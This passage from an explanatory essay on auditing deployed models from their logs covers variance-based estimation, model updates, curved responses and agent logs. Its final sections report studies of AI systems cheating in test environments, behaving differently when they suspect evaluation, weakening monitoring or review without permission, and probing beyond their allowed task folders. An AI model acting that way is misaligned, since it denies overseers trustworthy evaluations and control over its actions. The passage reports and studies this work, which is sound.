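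Suppose that only demand becomes more variable, that each season has 50 weeks, and that the recorded variances equal the true ones. If the variance of demand rises from 1 to 4, the auditor keeps every value from 0.17 to 1.54 at the 5 per cent level. Ordinary error bars would give 0.08 to 0.92, which understates how large the coefficient could be. If the variance rises only to 1.1, the test rejects no value, and the auditor would correctly report that the log does not narrow down the coefficient.

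The HetAR test of Akbal and Dovi applies this idea to their framework, in which a variable *Z* predicts how much the input varies:

1. Choose a candidate β and subtract β*x* from the decision.
2. Regress the result on the control variables and on the instrument constructed from *Z*.
3. Reject the candidate if the coefficient on the instrument is clearly different from zero.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep those that pass.

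The test allows for estimation error in the instrument itself, and for links between records that are close in time.

Akbal and Dovi simulated six designs, each with 1,000 datasets and a true coefficient of 0.5. Four designs had two regimes. In one of these, neither variance changed, so the data could not identify the coefficient. Two others had a hidden cause that affected both the input and the outcome. The remaining designs had a continuous measure of turbulence and a mismeasured input.

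With 500 records, the test rejected the true value about 10 per cent of the time, as intended, or less often in every design, so it remained safe even without identification. It rejected wrong values well when the data identified the coefficient, although it was too conservative in the design that combined feedback with a hidden common cause. In the identified designs with two regimes, the variance of the input's own disturbance differed fivefold between regimes, so the simulations don't show how often the test gives a useful result when the change is modest.

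HetAR also handles proportional changes if the auditor uses the version for two-way effects. When both variances rise from 1 to 4, every candidate passes, because for each one the slope of enquiries on the implied hidden inputs is the same in both seasons. The version that assumes equally variable hidden inputs would instead keep a range centred on −0.25 and reject the true value, because the test protects against weak identification but not against a false assumption.

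### Shared volatility

Shared volatility is the main example that Montiel Olea and colleagues give of how statistical assumptions about disturbances can fail. One common factor makes every disturbance more or less variable:

disturbance *j* = common volatility × independent noise *j*

Montiel Olea and colleagues describe a case in which the variances of all the disturbances rise and fall in proportion, so comparing regimes cannot separate the disturbances. They consider this case consistent with the Covid-19 recession and with the Great Moderation, a long period of unusually stable economic conditions. Methods that use the shape of the distribution instead of its variance can also fail here, because the disturbances are uncorrelated but not independent. A large value of one makes a large value of another more likely, and the estimates may then be arbitrary mixtures of the true effects. Montiel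 Olea and colleagues tested for independence in a standard model of US monetary policy and rejected it in some versions but not in others.

One argument for older methods is that researchers have to defend their assumptions with knowledge of institutions. Shared volatility is a realistic concern in a rent audit, because a pandemic could easily unsettle tenants' demand, competitors' prices and staff overrides at the same time.

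Supporters of identification through variances reply that the data can show whether the variances changed in proportion. Lütkepohl, Meitz and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Identification via Heteroskedasticity in Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, developed a test for two regimes with a known date of change. It starts from the factors by which the disturbances' variances grew, which are the eigenvalues of the two-regime problem, and compares their arithmetic mean with their geometric mean. The two means are equal only if the factors are equal. For two disturbances, normal data and *n* weeks in each season, the statistic is

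*Q* = *n* × log(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

and a value above 5.99 rejects equal factors at the 5 per cent level. Some earlier studies used a reference distribution that corresponds to a threshold of 3.84, so they probably declared their models identified too readily.

With factors of 4 and 2 and 50 weeks in each season, *Q* is about 2.9, so the auditor could not rule out proportional changes. Ruling them out would take just over 100 weeks in each season. With factors of 4 and 1, *Q* is about 11 and the test rejects equality. But F was only about 9 in that case, well below 23. As Lütkepohl and his co-authors warn, identification can be weak even when a model passes their test.

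Lütkepohl, Uzeda and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification of Heteroskedastic Structural Vector Autoregressions*, show that a single equation is identified if its disturbance's variance follows a path that is not proportional to any other's. They check this by weighing the evidence that a disturbance's variance changed at all, starting from a prior belief that it did not. The check can detect constant variance, but it is less of an answer to the critique because their volatility model excludes exactly proportional paths by assumption.

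Neither test shows that the disturbances are unrelated within each regime, and checking that takes at least three regimes.

### Comparing three or more regimes

Pairing the calm season with each turbulent one, and checking that the estimates of β agree, is what econometricians call an overidentification test.

Suppose that the variances of demand and the hidden inputs are 4 and 2 in the first turbulent season, and 4 and 1 in the second. Before the second, the operator raises β from 0.5 to 0.7 unannounced. Pairing the calm season with the first turbulent season gives an estimate of 0.5 for β, and pairing it with the second gives 0.76. With enough weeks of data, the auditor would be able to tell from the gap between the estimates that something other than volatility had changed, but not what.

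A test can also find disagreement where there is none. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments* (2025) finds that the usual test, known as J, rejects valid instruments too often when they are weak, sometimes severely so. In the paper's re-examination of a long-running attempt to estimate how willing people are to postpone spending when interest rates rise, J frequently rejected the instruments, while an alternative called KP often did not. The paper recommends KP. An auditor whose regimes disagree should therefore check how strong each comparison is before accusing the operator of changing the model.

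Estimates from different pairs of regimes can agree and still be wrong, because every pair may share the same bias. In simulations published in 2017, Chau found that two popular estimators based on changing variances can be substantially biased when the analyst assumes the wrong form of heteroskedasticity. Chau also found that the overidentification test available for one of them can have little power to detect the mistake. Comparing the two models' fit using a standard criterion that penalises complexity was a better way to tell which form was right.

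### Regimes with the wrong dates

Rigobon showed that mislabelled weeks do not bias the estimate if the labels are unrelated to what happened in each particular week. Suppose the auditor knows only roughly when the turbulent season began, and puts 10 of the 50 weeks on each side in the wrong group. When only demand has become more variable, the change in covariance shrinks from 0.67 to 0.4 and the change in variance from 1.33 to 0.8, so their ratio is still 0.5. The estimate is less precise, however, because the groups differ less.

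Picking the turbulent weeks from the log itself is much more dangerous. Suppose the data are normally distributed, and demand and the hidden inputs both have variance 1 throughout the log. The auditor labels as turbulent the half of the weeks in which enquiries were furthest from their average. The variance of enquiries will then be 13 times as high in the turbulent half as in the calm half. The simple ratio and the second ratio are both −0.25, and F is in the hundreds with 50 weeks in each half. The full equations also give −0.25, with no feedback from rents to enquiries. Every check passes, and the auditor reports that the model cuts rents when demand rises.

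This happens because the weeks were selected by their enquiries. Enquiries are unusually high when demand is high and the hidden inputs are low, because low hidden inputs reduce rents, which attracts more tenants. Choosing weeks with extreme enquiries therefore selects weeks in which demand and the hidden inputs moved in opposite directions. The two are unrelated in the log as a whole but related within each group, which violates the central assumption of the full equations.

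Lewis (2018), in *Identifying Shocks via Time-Varying Volatility*, showed this with a million simulated observations of two unrelated disturbances. Lewis sorted the observations by the size of the recorded variables and found that the covariance between the disturbances was 0.41 in the high group and −0.42 in the low group. Lewis then measured the resulting bias in 5,000 simulated datasets of 200 months each, which did contain calm and turbulent periods and had a true coefficient of 0.298.

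| How the analyst chose the regimes | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| True dates | 0.28 |
| Size of each month's own values | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| Average size over 7 months | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Average size over 13 months | 0.36 to 0.45 |

The ranges cover different measures of size and different cutoffs. One cutoff, a standard deviation above the mean, comes from Rigobon and Sack's study of how the Federal Reserve responds to share prices. Longer windows reduce the selection problem, because a run of coincidences is less likely than a single one. But they also mix calm and turbulent periods until the groups look alike, which makes identification weak again.

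When nobody knows the dates, Lewis proposes using the persistence of volatility instead. If turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks, the square of last week's enquiries predicts how variable this week's will be. In the simple case, where only demand changes its variance,

β = Cov(*x*ₜ*d*ₜ, *x*²ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*x*²ₜ, *x*²ₜ₋₁)

where *t* is the week and all variables are measured from their averages. Last week's enquiries cannot depend on this week's coincidences, so there is no selection. The method does need volatility to persist from one week to the next. Lewis found significant persistence in 99 of 128 monthly series on the US economy, but whether the inputs of a deployed model behave similarly is an open question. It also needs each week's disturbances to be unpredictable from earlier ones, so the auditor would first have to remove any lasting effect of previous weeks.

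An auditor can often avoid the problem by taking dates from outside the log. Term dates, public holidays and the start of a conference do not depend on what the model or its tenants did in a given week.

### What an audit report should show

With no record of success on deployed AI models to point to, an auditor has to show that the method suits the log in question. The report should include:

- The source of each regime's dates, and whether the auditor chose them before looking at the decisions and inputs.
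- The number of records in each regime, with the variances and covariances, so that readers can repeat the calculation.
- F and both ratios if the auditor used the simple method, or the growth factors and the test of their equality if the auditor used the full equations.
- Every value of the coefficient that the data did not reject, even if that is every possible value or two separate ranges. With the full equations, one range may surround the model's coefficient and the other the slope of the tenants' equation.
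- The estimate from each pair of regimes, where there are at least three, next to a measure of how strong each comparison is.
- A simulation that matches the log's length and volatility. The auditor generates artificial logs with a known coefficient, applies the method and counts how often the reported range contains the right answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues regard such simulations as the minimum that applied researchers should report.
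- Evidence from outside the log for the assumptions that these tests cannot check, such as a changelog for the model or rents at buildings where landlords set prices by hand.

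## Changing models, curved responses and yes-or-no decisions

The regime comparisons described so far assume that the model follows one rule throughout, and most also assume that the rule is linear. Economists can often defend both assumptions as approximations to human behaviour, which tends to change slowly. AI systems are more likely to violate them, because an operator can replace the whole rule overnight and many models have curved responses or produce yes-or-no decisions.

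### How a changed coefficient distorts the ratio

Take the loan model, limit = β × income + ε, with hidden inputs that are unrelated to income. If the bank changes the coefficient from β₁ to β₂ between two years, the simple variance ratio becomes

ratio = β₂ + (β₂ − β₁) × *V*₁ / (*V*₂ − *V*₁)

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of income in the two years. The last term magnifies the bank's change, and the magnification grows as the two variances get closer. In the table, the coefficient starts at 0.5 and the hidden inputs have a variance of 0.5 in both years.

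| Variance of income | New coefficient | Simple ratio | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 0.5 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Rises from 2 to 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.91 |
| Rises from 2 to 2.2 | 0.4 | −0.60 | 1.23 |

When the variance doubles, a small update to the model moves both ratios by similar amounts, so comparing the ratios would probably not reveal the update. When the variance barely changes, the same update can reverse the sign of the estimate. Ordinary regression on each year alone would have given the right coefficients here, but only because the hidden inputs happen to be unrelated to income.

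Updates are also likely to coincide with changes of regime, because operators retrain models when the data change. Suppose the amount an applicant can repay rises one for one with true income, and stated income contains an error with variance 1. Each year the bank fits a regression to predict repayment from stated income. When true income has a variance of 1, the best coefficient on stated income is 0.5. When that variance rises to 3, stated income becomes more reliable and the retrained model uses a coefficient of 0.75.

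The covariance between stated income and the model's output then rises from 1 to 3, and the variance of stated income rises from 2 to 4. The ratio of these increases is 1, which is the effect of true income on what people can repay, not a coefficient the model ever used. This happens because a regression's predictions have the same covariance with its input as the outcomes it was fitted to. The auditor would mistake a correct estimate about borrowers for a fact about the model.

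### Lending Club's refreshed ratings

Tan and colleagues used a transparent model to imitate the scores of the online lender Lending Club, which says it refreshes its models periodically. Their data were loans issued from 2007 to 2011, and they let the effect of home ownership differ by year of issue.

Tan and colleagues trained one model on actual defaults and another to imitate Lending Club's rating. In the first, having a mortgage raised the risk more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans. This interaction reached 0.2 on the model's log-odds scale but was much smaller in the second model. They wrote only that this "could indicate" that Lending Club updates its model conservatively and with a delay.

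Their caution is justified. A lender rating loans in 2007 could not yet know which would default, so even a promptly updated model would have lagged behind. The imitation was also imperfect, with a typical error of about 2.5 points on a scale of 2 to 36, and may have smoothed out part of the pattern. A frozen model could also produce some interaction if an unlogged input changed among mortgage holders during the crisis. An auditor who knew the date of each refresh could train a separate imitation for each version and check whether the effect of a mortgage jumped on those dates.

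### Allowing coefficients to change

Econometricians call a lasting change in a system's coefficients a structural break. Bacchiocchi and Fanelli (2015), in *Identification in Structural Vector Autoregressive models with structural changes*, worked out what an analyst needs to identify a system whose coefficients and variances change together. With *n* variables, two regimes provide *n*(*n* + 1) variances and covariances, but there are 2*n*² unknowns if every coefficient may change. The analyst must therefore add at least *n*(*n* − 1) restrictions from outside the data.

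For rents and enquiries, that means six figures and eight unknowns, so two restrictions are needed. The standard two-regime method holds β and the tenants' response, ϑ, constant. An auditor who suspects an update could instead let β change and assume that ϑ and the variance of the hidden inputs stayed the same.

Suppose the operator raised β from 0.5 to 0.7 while the variance of outside demand rose from 1 to 4, the case in which the simple ratio was a misleading 1.00. Under the new restrictions, the six equations have two solutions. The correct one has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7 and a ϑ of −1. The auditor can safely dismiss the other, because it has enquiries rising by about 36 per cent whenever rents rise by 1 per cent.

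Having enough restrictions doesn't guarantee a solution. Bacchiocchi and Fanelli studied US output, inflation and interest rates before and after a break in 1979. One of their models had as many figures as unknowns, twelve of each, but the equations still did not determine the unknowns. The researchers also had to assume that the interest rate's response to monetary policy shocks was the same in both periods. Their estimates suggested that the Federal Reserve reacted clearly to output and inflation only after the break.

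A break helps to identify a system only if some of its parameters stay fixed. Bacchiocchi and Fanelli call the choice of which ones to hold fixed a difficult open question, and they use economic reasoning to make it. For the model's parameters, an auditor can use documentation, such as a release note stating that an update changed only how the model treats one input.

Comparing only seasons within a single version of the model is simpler, but a version may not last long enough. In the rent example, the auditor needed about 125 weeks in each season to rule out serious bias from weak identification. If the operator updates the model every quarter, each version lasts only 13 weeks, so weekly records would be too coarse and the auditor would need the time of each decision.

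### Finding out whether a language model has changed

All of this requires the auditor to know when the model changed, which a changelog may not record. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, ran with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and could have recorded them in a changelog. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

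Chauvin and his co-authors developed a cheap way to detect such changes by querying the model. They send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible token was. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over time. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices.

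The team monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the true error rate is unknown. The method also can't distinguish a new model from the same model running on new hardware or software.

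*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes in a model from its replies alone. The researchers developed it because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned log probabilities. The method uses inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. When the model's randomness is set to its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and noticeably alter the replies. The researchers find these inputs by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints. One of the changes that the monitoring detected was public. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to Chauvin in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM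 APIs*.

Newer work still depends on queries. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for services that pass requests on to other companies' models. An auditor who has only logs can't use any of these methods, but could ask for the results if the operator runs one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest their tracking method as an addition to providers' internal tests.

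The auditor can also search the log for inputs that recur. A single pair of identical inputs with different decisions proves that the rule changed, but only if the log records every input and the model has no randomness. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, built 99 imitations of members of the US Congress from one fixed language model, giving each the tweets of a different member. They asked every imitation the same questions at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. Answers about public health shifted most around the first two years of Covid-19, although only the available tweets had changed, not the language model. In a log that omitted the tweets, this shift would be indistinguishable from a silent update to the model.

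### A frozen rule that looks like a changed one

A curved response can also look like a model update. Suppose a frozen model follows the rule *d* = *x*², with no hidden inputs. If the input was around 1 last season and is around 3 this season, regression gives a coefficient of about 2 and then about 6, because those are the curve's slopes at those points. The auditor may conclude that the operator tripled the coefficient.

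The variance ratio can be further off. If the input is spread symmetrically around its average in both seasons, and its average rises from 1 to 3 while its variance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the variance ratio is 7.3, well above the slope at either average. The ratio of the changes in averages is 4.15, close to the slope halfway between the two averages.

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, explain why some methods work better than others on curved responses. If an input is unrelated to the hidden inputs, its regression slope is a weighted average of the curve's slopes at different points. The weights are never negative, peak near the input's average, and depend only on the input's distribution. The regression slope is therefore positive if the curve rises everywhere. It can still differ between seasons when the rule stays the same, because the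 weights shift with the input's distribution.

Adding a squared term lets the regression fit a curve, but if the true curve is not quadratic, the fitted one may slope downwards where the true one rises.

Comparisons of variance lack this protection because some of their weights can be negative. Suppose a rent model cuts rents by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent that enquiries fall below normal, but never raises them above the standard rent. In the calm season, enquiries are 2 per cent below normal in a third of weeks and 1 per cent above in the rest. In the turbulent season, they are 3 per cent above normal in a quarter of weeks and 1 per cent below in the rest. Average enquiries are normal in both seasons, but their variance rises from 2 to 3.

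The covariance between enquiries and rents falls from 1.33 to 0.75, which makes the simple ratio −0.58. An auditor would report that the model cuts rents when enquiries rise, which it never does. Regression gives 0.67 in the calm season and 0.25 in the turbulent one, both between the rule's true slopes of 0 and 1. The second ratio is 1.2, so comparing the two ratios would at least show that something is wrong. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller note that the straight-line assumption can be tested this way.

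An auditor who drops the assumption altogether can learn very little. Suppose outside demand, which the auditor does not observe, becomes more variable but keeps the same average. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller prove that, even if the auditor knows exactly how the spread of demand changed, the records always fit some model in which a rise in demand has the same effect as an equal fall. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether rents tend to go up or down with demand. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller add that, without a specific formula for the response, there is no basic distinction between a change in coefficients and a change in variances.

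### Comparing only the inputs that both seasons share

If the two seasons' inputs overlap, the auditor can compare decisions at the same input values. Suppose *x* runs from 0 to 2.5 in one season and from 1.5 to 4 in the other. At *x* = 2, the frozen model with the rule *d* = *x*² outputs 4 in both seasons. If the decisions agree at every shared value, the rule did not change between 1.5 and 2.5, and the different regression slopes came from the curve.

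The seasons have to be compared value by value, or at least within narrow bands of values. If one season's records cluster around 1.6 and the other's around 2.4, regressions restricted to the shared range will still give slopes of about 3.2 and 4.8.

Several problems remain after restricting the range:

- **Inputs outside the overlap.** The operator may have changed how the model treats values above 2.5, and the older records could not reveal it.
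- **Hidden inputs.** If their average differs between seasons, decisions at the same *x* will differ although the rule is the same.
- **Many inputs.** Ten inputs with five bands each form nearly ten million combinations, so few records will have a close match in the other season, even if each input overlaps by itself.
- **Feedback.** Keeping only the weeks with enquiries in a certain range makes demand and the hidden inputs related, just as picking turbulent weeks by their enquiries did.

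Restricting the data to the overlapping range is useful for checking whether a rule is stable, but it also removes extreme values, which account for much of the change in variance. This can leave too little variation for a variance method to estimate the coefficient.

### When variance decides who is approved

Many deployed models end with a cut-off. Suppose a lender's model adds up its inputs and approves anyone whose total exceeds a fixed number. An applicant whose logged inputs come to one unit below the cut-off gets the loan only if the hidden inputs add more than 1. If the hidden inputs are normally distributed around zero, the chance depends on their standard deviation, the square root of their variance:

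| Logged inputs put the applicant | Approved, standard deviation 1 | Approved, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the cut-off | 16% | 31% |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the cut-off | 84% | 69% |

If the spread doubles between seasons, the frozen model seems to have become more lenient with weak applicants and stricter with strong ones. The logged inputs also seem to matter less, since moving from one unit below the cut-off to the cut-off now raises the approval rate by 19 percentage points instead of 34. Matching applicants on their logged inputs doesn't help, because each row of the table already matches them. A test of invariance would correctly find that approvals had changed for the same logged inputs, but the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had been updated.

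A change in the logged input alone also distorts the variance ratio. Suppose the model approves an applicant when *x* + ε is above zero, where both are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. The chance of approval then rises with *x* at an average rate of 28 percentage points per unit. If the variance of *x* rises to 4 in another season, the average rate falls to 18 points because more applicants are far from the cut-off. The variance ratio is 14 points, which is below the average rate in both seasons.

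The best remedy is to ask the operator for the score behind each decision. If the score is a straight-line function of the inputs, the earlier methods apply to it. If the log contains every input and the model has no randomness, the auditor will see a sharp cut-off with no approvals below it. An approval rate of 16 per cent below the cut-off is evidence that something is missing from the log.

### The same problem in tests for hiring discrimination

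The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 about studies of hiring discrimination. In one common design, the correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good but carry names suggesting different races or sexes. If one group gets fewer replies, they attribute the gap to discrimination.

Heckman and Siegelman showed that this can be wrong even if employers expect both groups to be equally productive on average. Suppose employers believe that the qualities an application doesn't show vary twice as much in one group, and invite anyone who seems likely enough to clear a fixed standard. The table then describes the two groups instead of two seasons. With weak applications, employers invite 31 per cent of applicants from the more variable group and 16 per cent from the other, so the study's results suggest discrimination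 against the less variable group. With strong applications, the same employers appear to discriminate against the more variable group.

Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* proposes sending applications of differing quality. A qualification affects a group's chances less when the group's hidden qualities vary more, so comparing the effect across groups shows their relative spread. The calculation uses a probit model, which converts each approval rate into a distance from the cut-off, measured in standard deviations. In the table, 16 per cent becomes −1, 31 per cent becomes −0.5 and 50 per cent becomes 0. One more unit of qualification moves the first group from −1 to 0 and the second from −0.5 to 0, so the second group's spread is twice as large. Multiplying its −0.5 by 2 gives −1, the same as the first group, and the apparent discrimination disappears.

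The method assumes that the hiring standard is fixed, hidden qualities are normally distributed, and employers value qualifications equally in both groups. With several qualifications, the last assumption is partly testable, because a difference in the spread of hidden qualities should shrink every qualification's effect by the same factor. But an employer who discriminated by giving one group half credit for every qualification would also pass this test.

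Neumark applied the method to 4,784 applications from a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which used names that suggested Black or white applicants. The callback rate was 9.65 per cent for white-sounding names and about 3 percentage points lower for Black-sounding ones. Better applications raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding ones.

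This pattern suggests that the hidden spread is larger for Black applicants, by an estimated factor of 1.15 to 1.37. Because the applications seem to have been below employers' standard on average, the larger spread would have helped Black applicants and masked part of the discrimination. With the effect of the larger spread removed, the estimated gap grows to between 5.4 and 8.6 points.

The correction is uncertain. None of the estimated factors differed significantly from 1, and only the largest of the four estimated gaps was clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates became more precise when Neumark kept only the qualifications with larger effects for white applicants, but that choice makes the method more likely to find a larger spread for Black applicants. In simulations, the method removed the bias when its assumptions held. When Neumark simulated one violation of the equal-value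 assumption, the method still estimated the direction of discrimination correctly, but not its size.

An auditor could compare seasons in the same way. If the probit coefficients of all the logged inputs shrink by the same factor, a larger hidden spread is a plausible cause, although an operator who reduced every weight equally would produce the same pattern. If only one coefficient shrinks, a change in how the model treats that input is more likely. This method is borrowed by analogy from hiring studies, where researchers assign qualifications at random, but in a deployment log the logged inputs may be related to the hidden ones, and that relation can also change between seasons.

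## Language-model agents and the limits of behavioural data

Rents, incomes and credit limits are numbers, and the operator decides which of them a model receives. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Its inputs are text, tool results and notes from earlier work, and it selects many of them itself. Only arguments, not empirical results, support applying the methods described so far to such agents.

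A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, can look up past orders, and keeps a notebook that persists across requests.

### Choosing what to measure in a text

This agent's log could be more complete than a pricing model's, because the language model reads only text before it acts, and the operator can store all of it. But an auditor can't run a regression on raw text and has to choose features to measure, such as the message's tone or whether it mentions a lawyer. Any influential feature left unmeasured becomes a hidden input, so an analysis of text will usually have some.

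Suppose the agent pays €20 to customers who mention a lawyer and nothing to anyone else, and the auditor measures only whether a message is angry. If half of the angry messages and a tenth of the calm ones mention a lawyer, angry customers receive €8 more on average, and the auditor wrongly reports that anger drives refunds. Then a news story about lawsuits against online shops raises the share of calm customers who mention a lawyer to 30 per cent, and the gap shrinks to €4. With enough records, a test of invariance would reject anger as the only input, so the auditor would know that something was missing.

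Unlike the questionnaire answers missing from the COMPAS data, the missing feature is still in the stored text, so the auditor can go back and measure it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a method, designed for behavioural experiments with text outcomes, for judging how much a list of features leaves out. A language model proposes a few themes and rubrics for scoring them. Researchers then compare predictions based on the themes with those of an unrestricted predictor.

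An auditor could adapt this to input text. If half of the messages in the refund log are angry, anger accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in refunds before the news story, while a predictor given the whole message could account for all of it. A gap that large means the auditor should look for more features. A small gap is weaker evidence, because features can predict a decision well without driving it.

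Other hidden inputs are outside the text. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists query difficulty, user group and routing as factors that distort comparisons in agents' logs. For example, an operator may route difficult requests to a stronger language model. If the log doesn't record which model handled each request, a difference between the two models will look like an effect of difficulty.

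### Inputs that the agent fetches

Rents affected later enquiries through the tenants' reactions. An agent affects its own later inputs more directly, by choosing what to read.

Suppose half of the refund requests contain a phrase that the auditor has not measured. The agent opens the customer's order history for 80 per cent of these requests and for 20 per cent of the others. It refuses 60 per cent of the requests with the phrase and 10 per cent of those without it, whatever the history contains. In the log, the agent refuses 50 per cent of requests after opening the history and 20 per cent without opening it, although the history had no effect. Exact timestamps don't solve this problem, because the phrase comes before both the lookup and the refusal.

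A change in a document's contents is more useful to the auditor than a difference in whether the agent opened it. If a database fault on a known date deletes older orders from every order history, the agent starts to read different text for reasons unrelated to the customer's wording. The date can then serve as an instrument for the content of the history, provided nothing else changed and the agent could not see the difference before opening the history.

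The customer's message may also affect the refund indirectly, because it affects what the agent looks up. To estimate the message's direct effect, the auditor would compare requests with the same fetched text. But selecting requests this way can make unrelated features of the message correlated, just as selecting weeks by their enquiries did in the rent example. And if the agent always opens the history for claims above €500, the auditor has no record of how it would treat such a claim without doing so.

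### Memory between tasks

After one fraudulent claim, the refund agent might write in its notebook that customers who order late at night often lie, and then refuse more of their claims. If the log contains the notebook as it stood before each decision, the auditor can treat the note as another text input. Otherwise the auditor may see the extra refusals and think the operator has updated the model. Notes from a calm season can also influence decisions in a turbulent one, which makes the two regimes harder to separate.

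Memory also reduces the information in a log. If the outcomes of any two tasks by the same agent have a correlation of 0.5, an average over 200 agents with 18 tasks each is about as precise as an average over 380 uncorrelated tasks, although the log contains 3,600.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who learn during an experiment. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of each action given everything the participant has already seen and done, averaging over unobservable internal states. An auditor could treat an agent's memory the same way, but would need a theory of how earlier tasks change later decisions.

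### Why auditors still want records of real use

An auditor who can run the agent avoids many of these problems but still has reasons to want records of real use. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so it is increasingly important to track what agents do in use and to understand incidents afterwards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's pre-release model tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

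A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often remark that they are being tested, guess at what the test measures and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied succeeded less often in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and telling it incorrectly moved the rate in the opposite direction.

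*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports a larger effect from adding a single line to a test environment that tempted models to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes its findings as very tentative. They do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because the line hints at what the test measures.

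Together these results suggest that an auditor can't correct for test awareness with a fixed adjustment. OpenAI's models looked worse in tests than in use, but the line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 look better.

A developer can make its tests more realistic by using a new model to replay real conversations, as OpenAI proposes in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. This requires private conversations and access to the model. Public conversations are an imperfect substitute because people's use of AI has changed so much in recent years, as OpenAI points out elsewhere.

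Real sessions can already show how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to score 8,600 coding-agent sessions against a rubric. Severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9 per cent of sessions in a public dataset and 0.0 per cent in Transluce's own traffic. The two datasets may differ in users, tasks and models, so the gap does not show which inputs led to the behaviour. Zhang also warns against comparing models, since each worked on a different, non-random subset of sessions.

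### Studying agents as a cohort

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, November 2026) proposed studying agents the way epidemiologists study people. A cohort study follows a defined population, records what its members do without instruction, and relates this to what happens later. The Nurses' Health Study linked smoking to strokes this way. In the proposal, each agent is a cohort member, its underlying language model corresponds to its genes, and its age is the number of tasks it has completed.

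The researchers illustrated the design with two studies in a simulated working environment, using agents built on nine models. In the safety study, they gave each of 200 agents the same 18 data-analysis tasks and specified which files each task required. They defined "curiosity" as opening any other file in the task folder, and "probing" as going beyond the folder, for example by searching the system. Curiosity occurred in 23 per cent of the 3,600 task runs and probing in 18 per cent.

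After adjusting for the underlying model, the task and the number of commands so far, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in a task as for agents that had never been curious (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the association is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about 25 per cent of probing (interval 5 to 38 per cent).

The reliability study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks and recorded whether they examined the data before choosing how to analyse it. The agents failed, giving a wrong answer or none, in 30 per cent of the 2,120 attempts. Each standard deviation increase in how often an agent had previously checked the data was associated with 0.82 times the odds of failure on the next task (interval 0.67 to 0.98). If this association is causal, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would prevent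 about 7 per cent of the failures (interval 0 to 14 per cent).

Jiang and Colditz say the associations can be interpreted as causal only if the analysis adjusted for everything that affects both the behaviour and the outcome, and that the data alone cannot test whether it did. They add that the results show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave.

A hidden cause could produce the safety result. Suppose that in half of the tasks the agent's notebook happens to encourage a wide search, and that in those tasks the agent is curious 40 per cent of the time and probes 30 per cent of the time. In the other tasks, both rates are 6 per cent. Suppose also that curiosity has no effect on probing. These numbers reproduce the observed rates of 23 per cent for curiosity and 18 per cent for probing, and give an odds ratio of 2.0 between the two. The agents did carry notebooks between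 tasks, and the analysis did not adjust for their contents.

The change in curiosity over time doesn't show whether curiosity causes probing. Curiosity fell from 32 per cent of the first six tasks to 19 per cent of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17 and 19 per cent. If curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, that fall should have reduced probing by about an eighth, too small a change for the study to detect.

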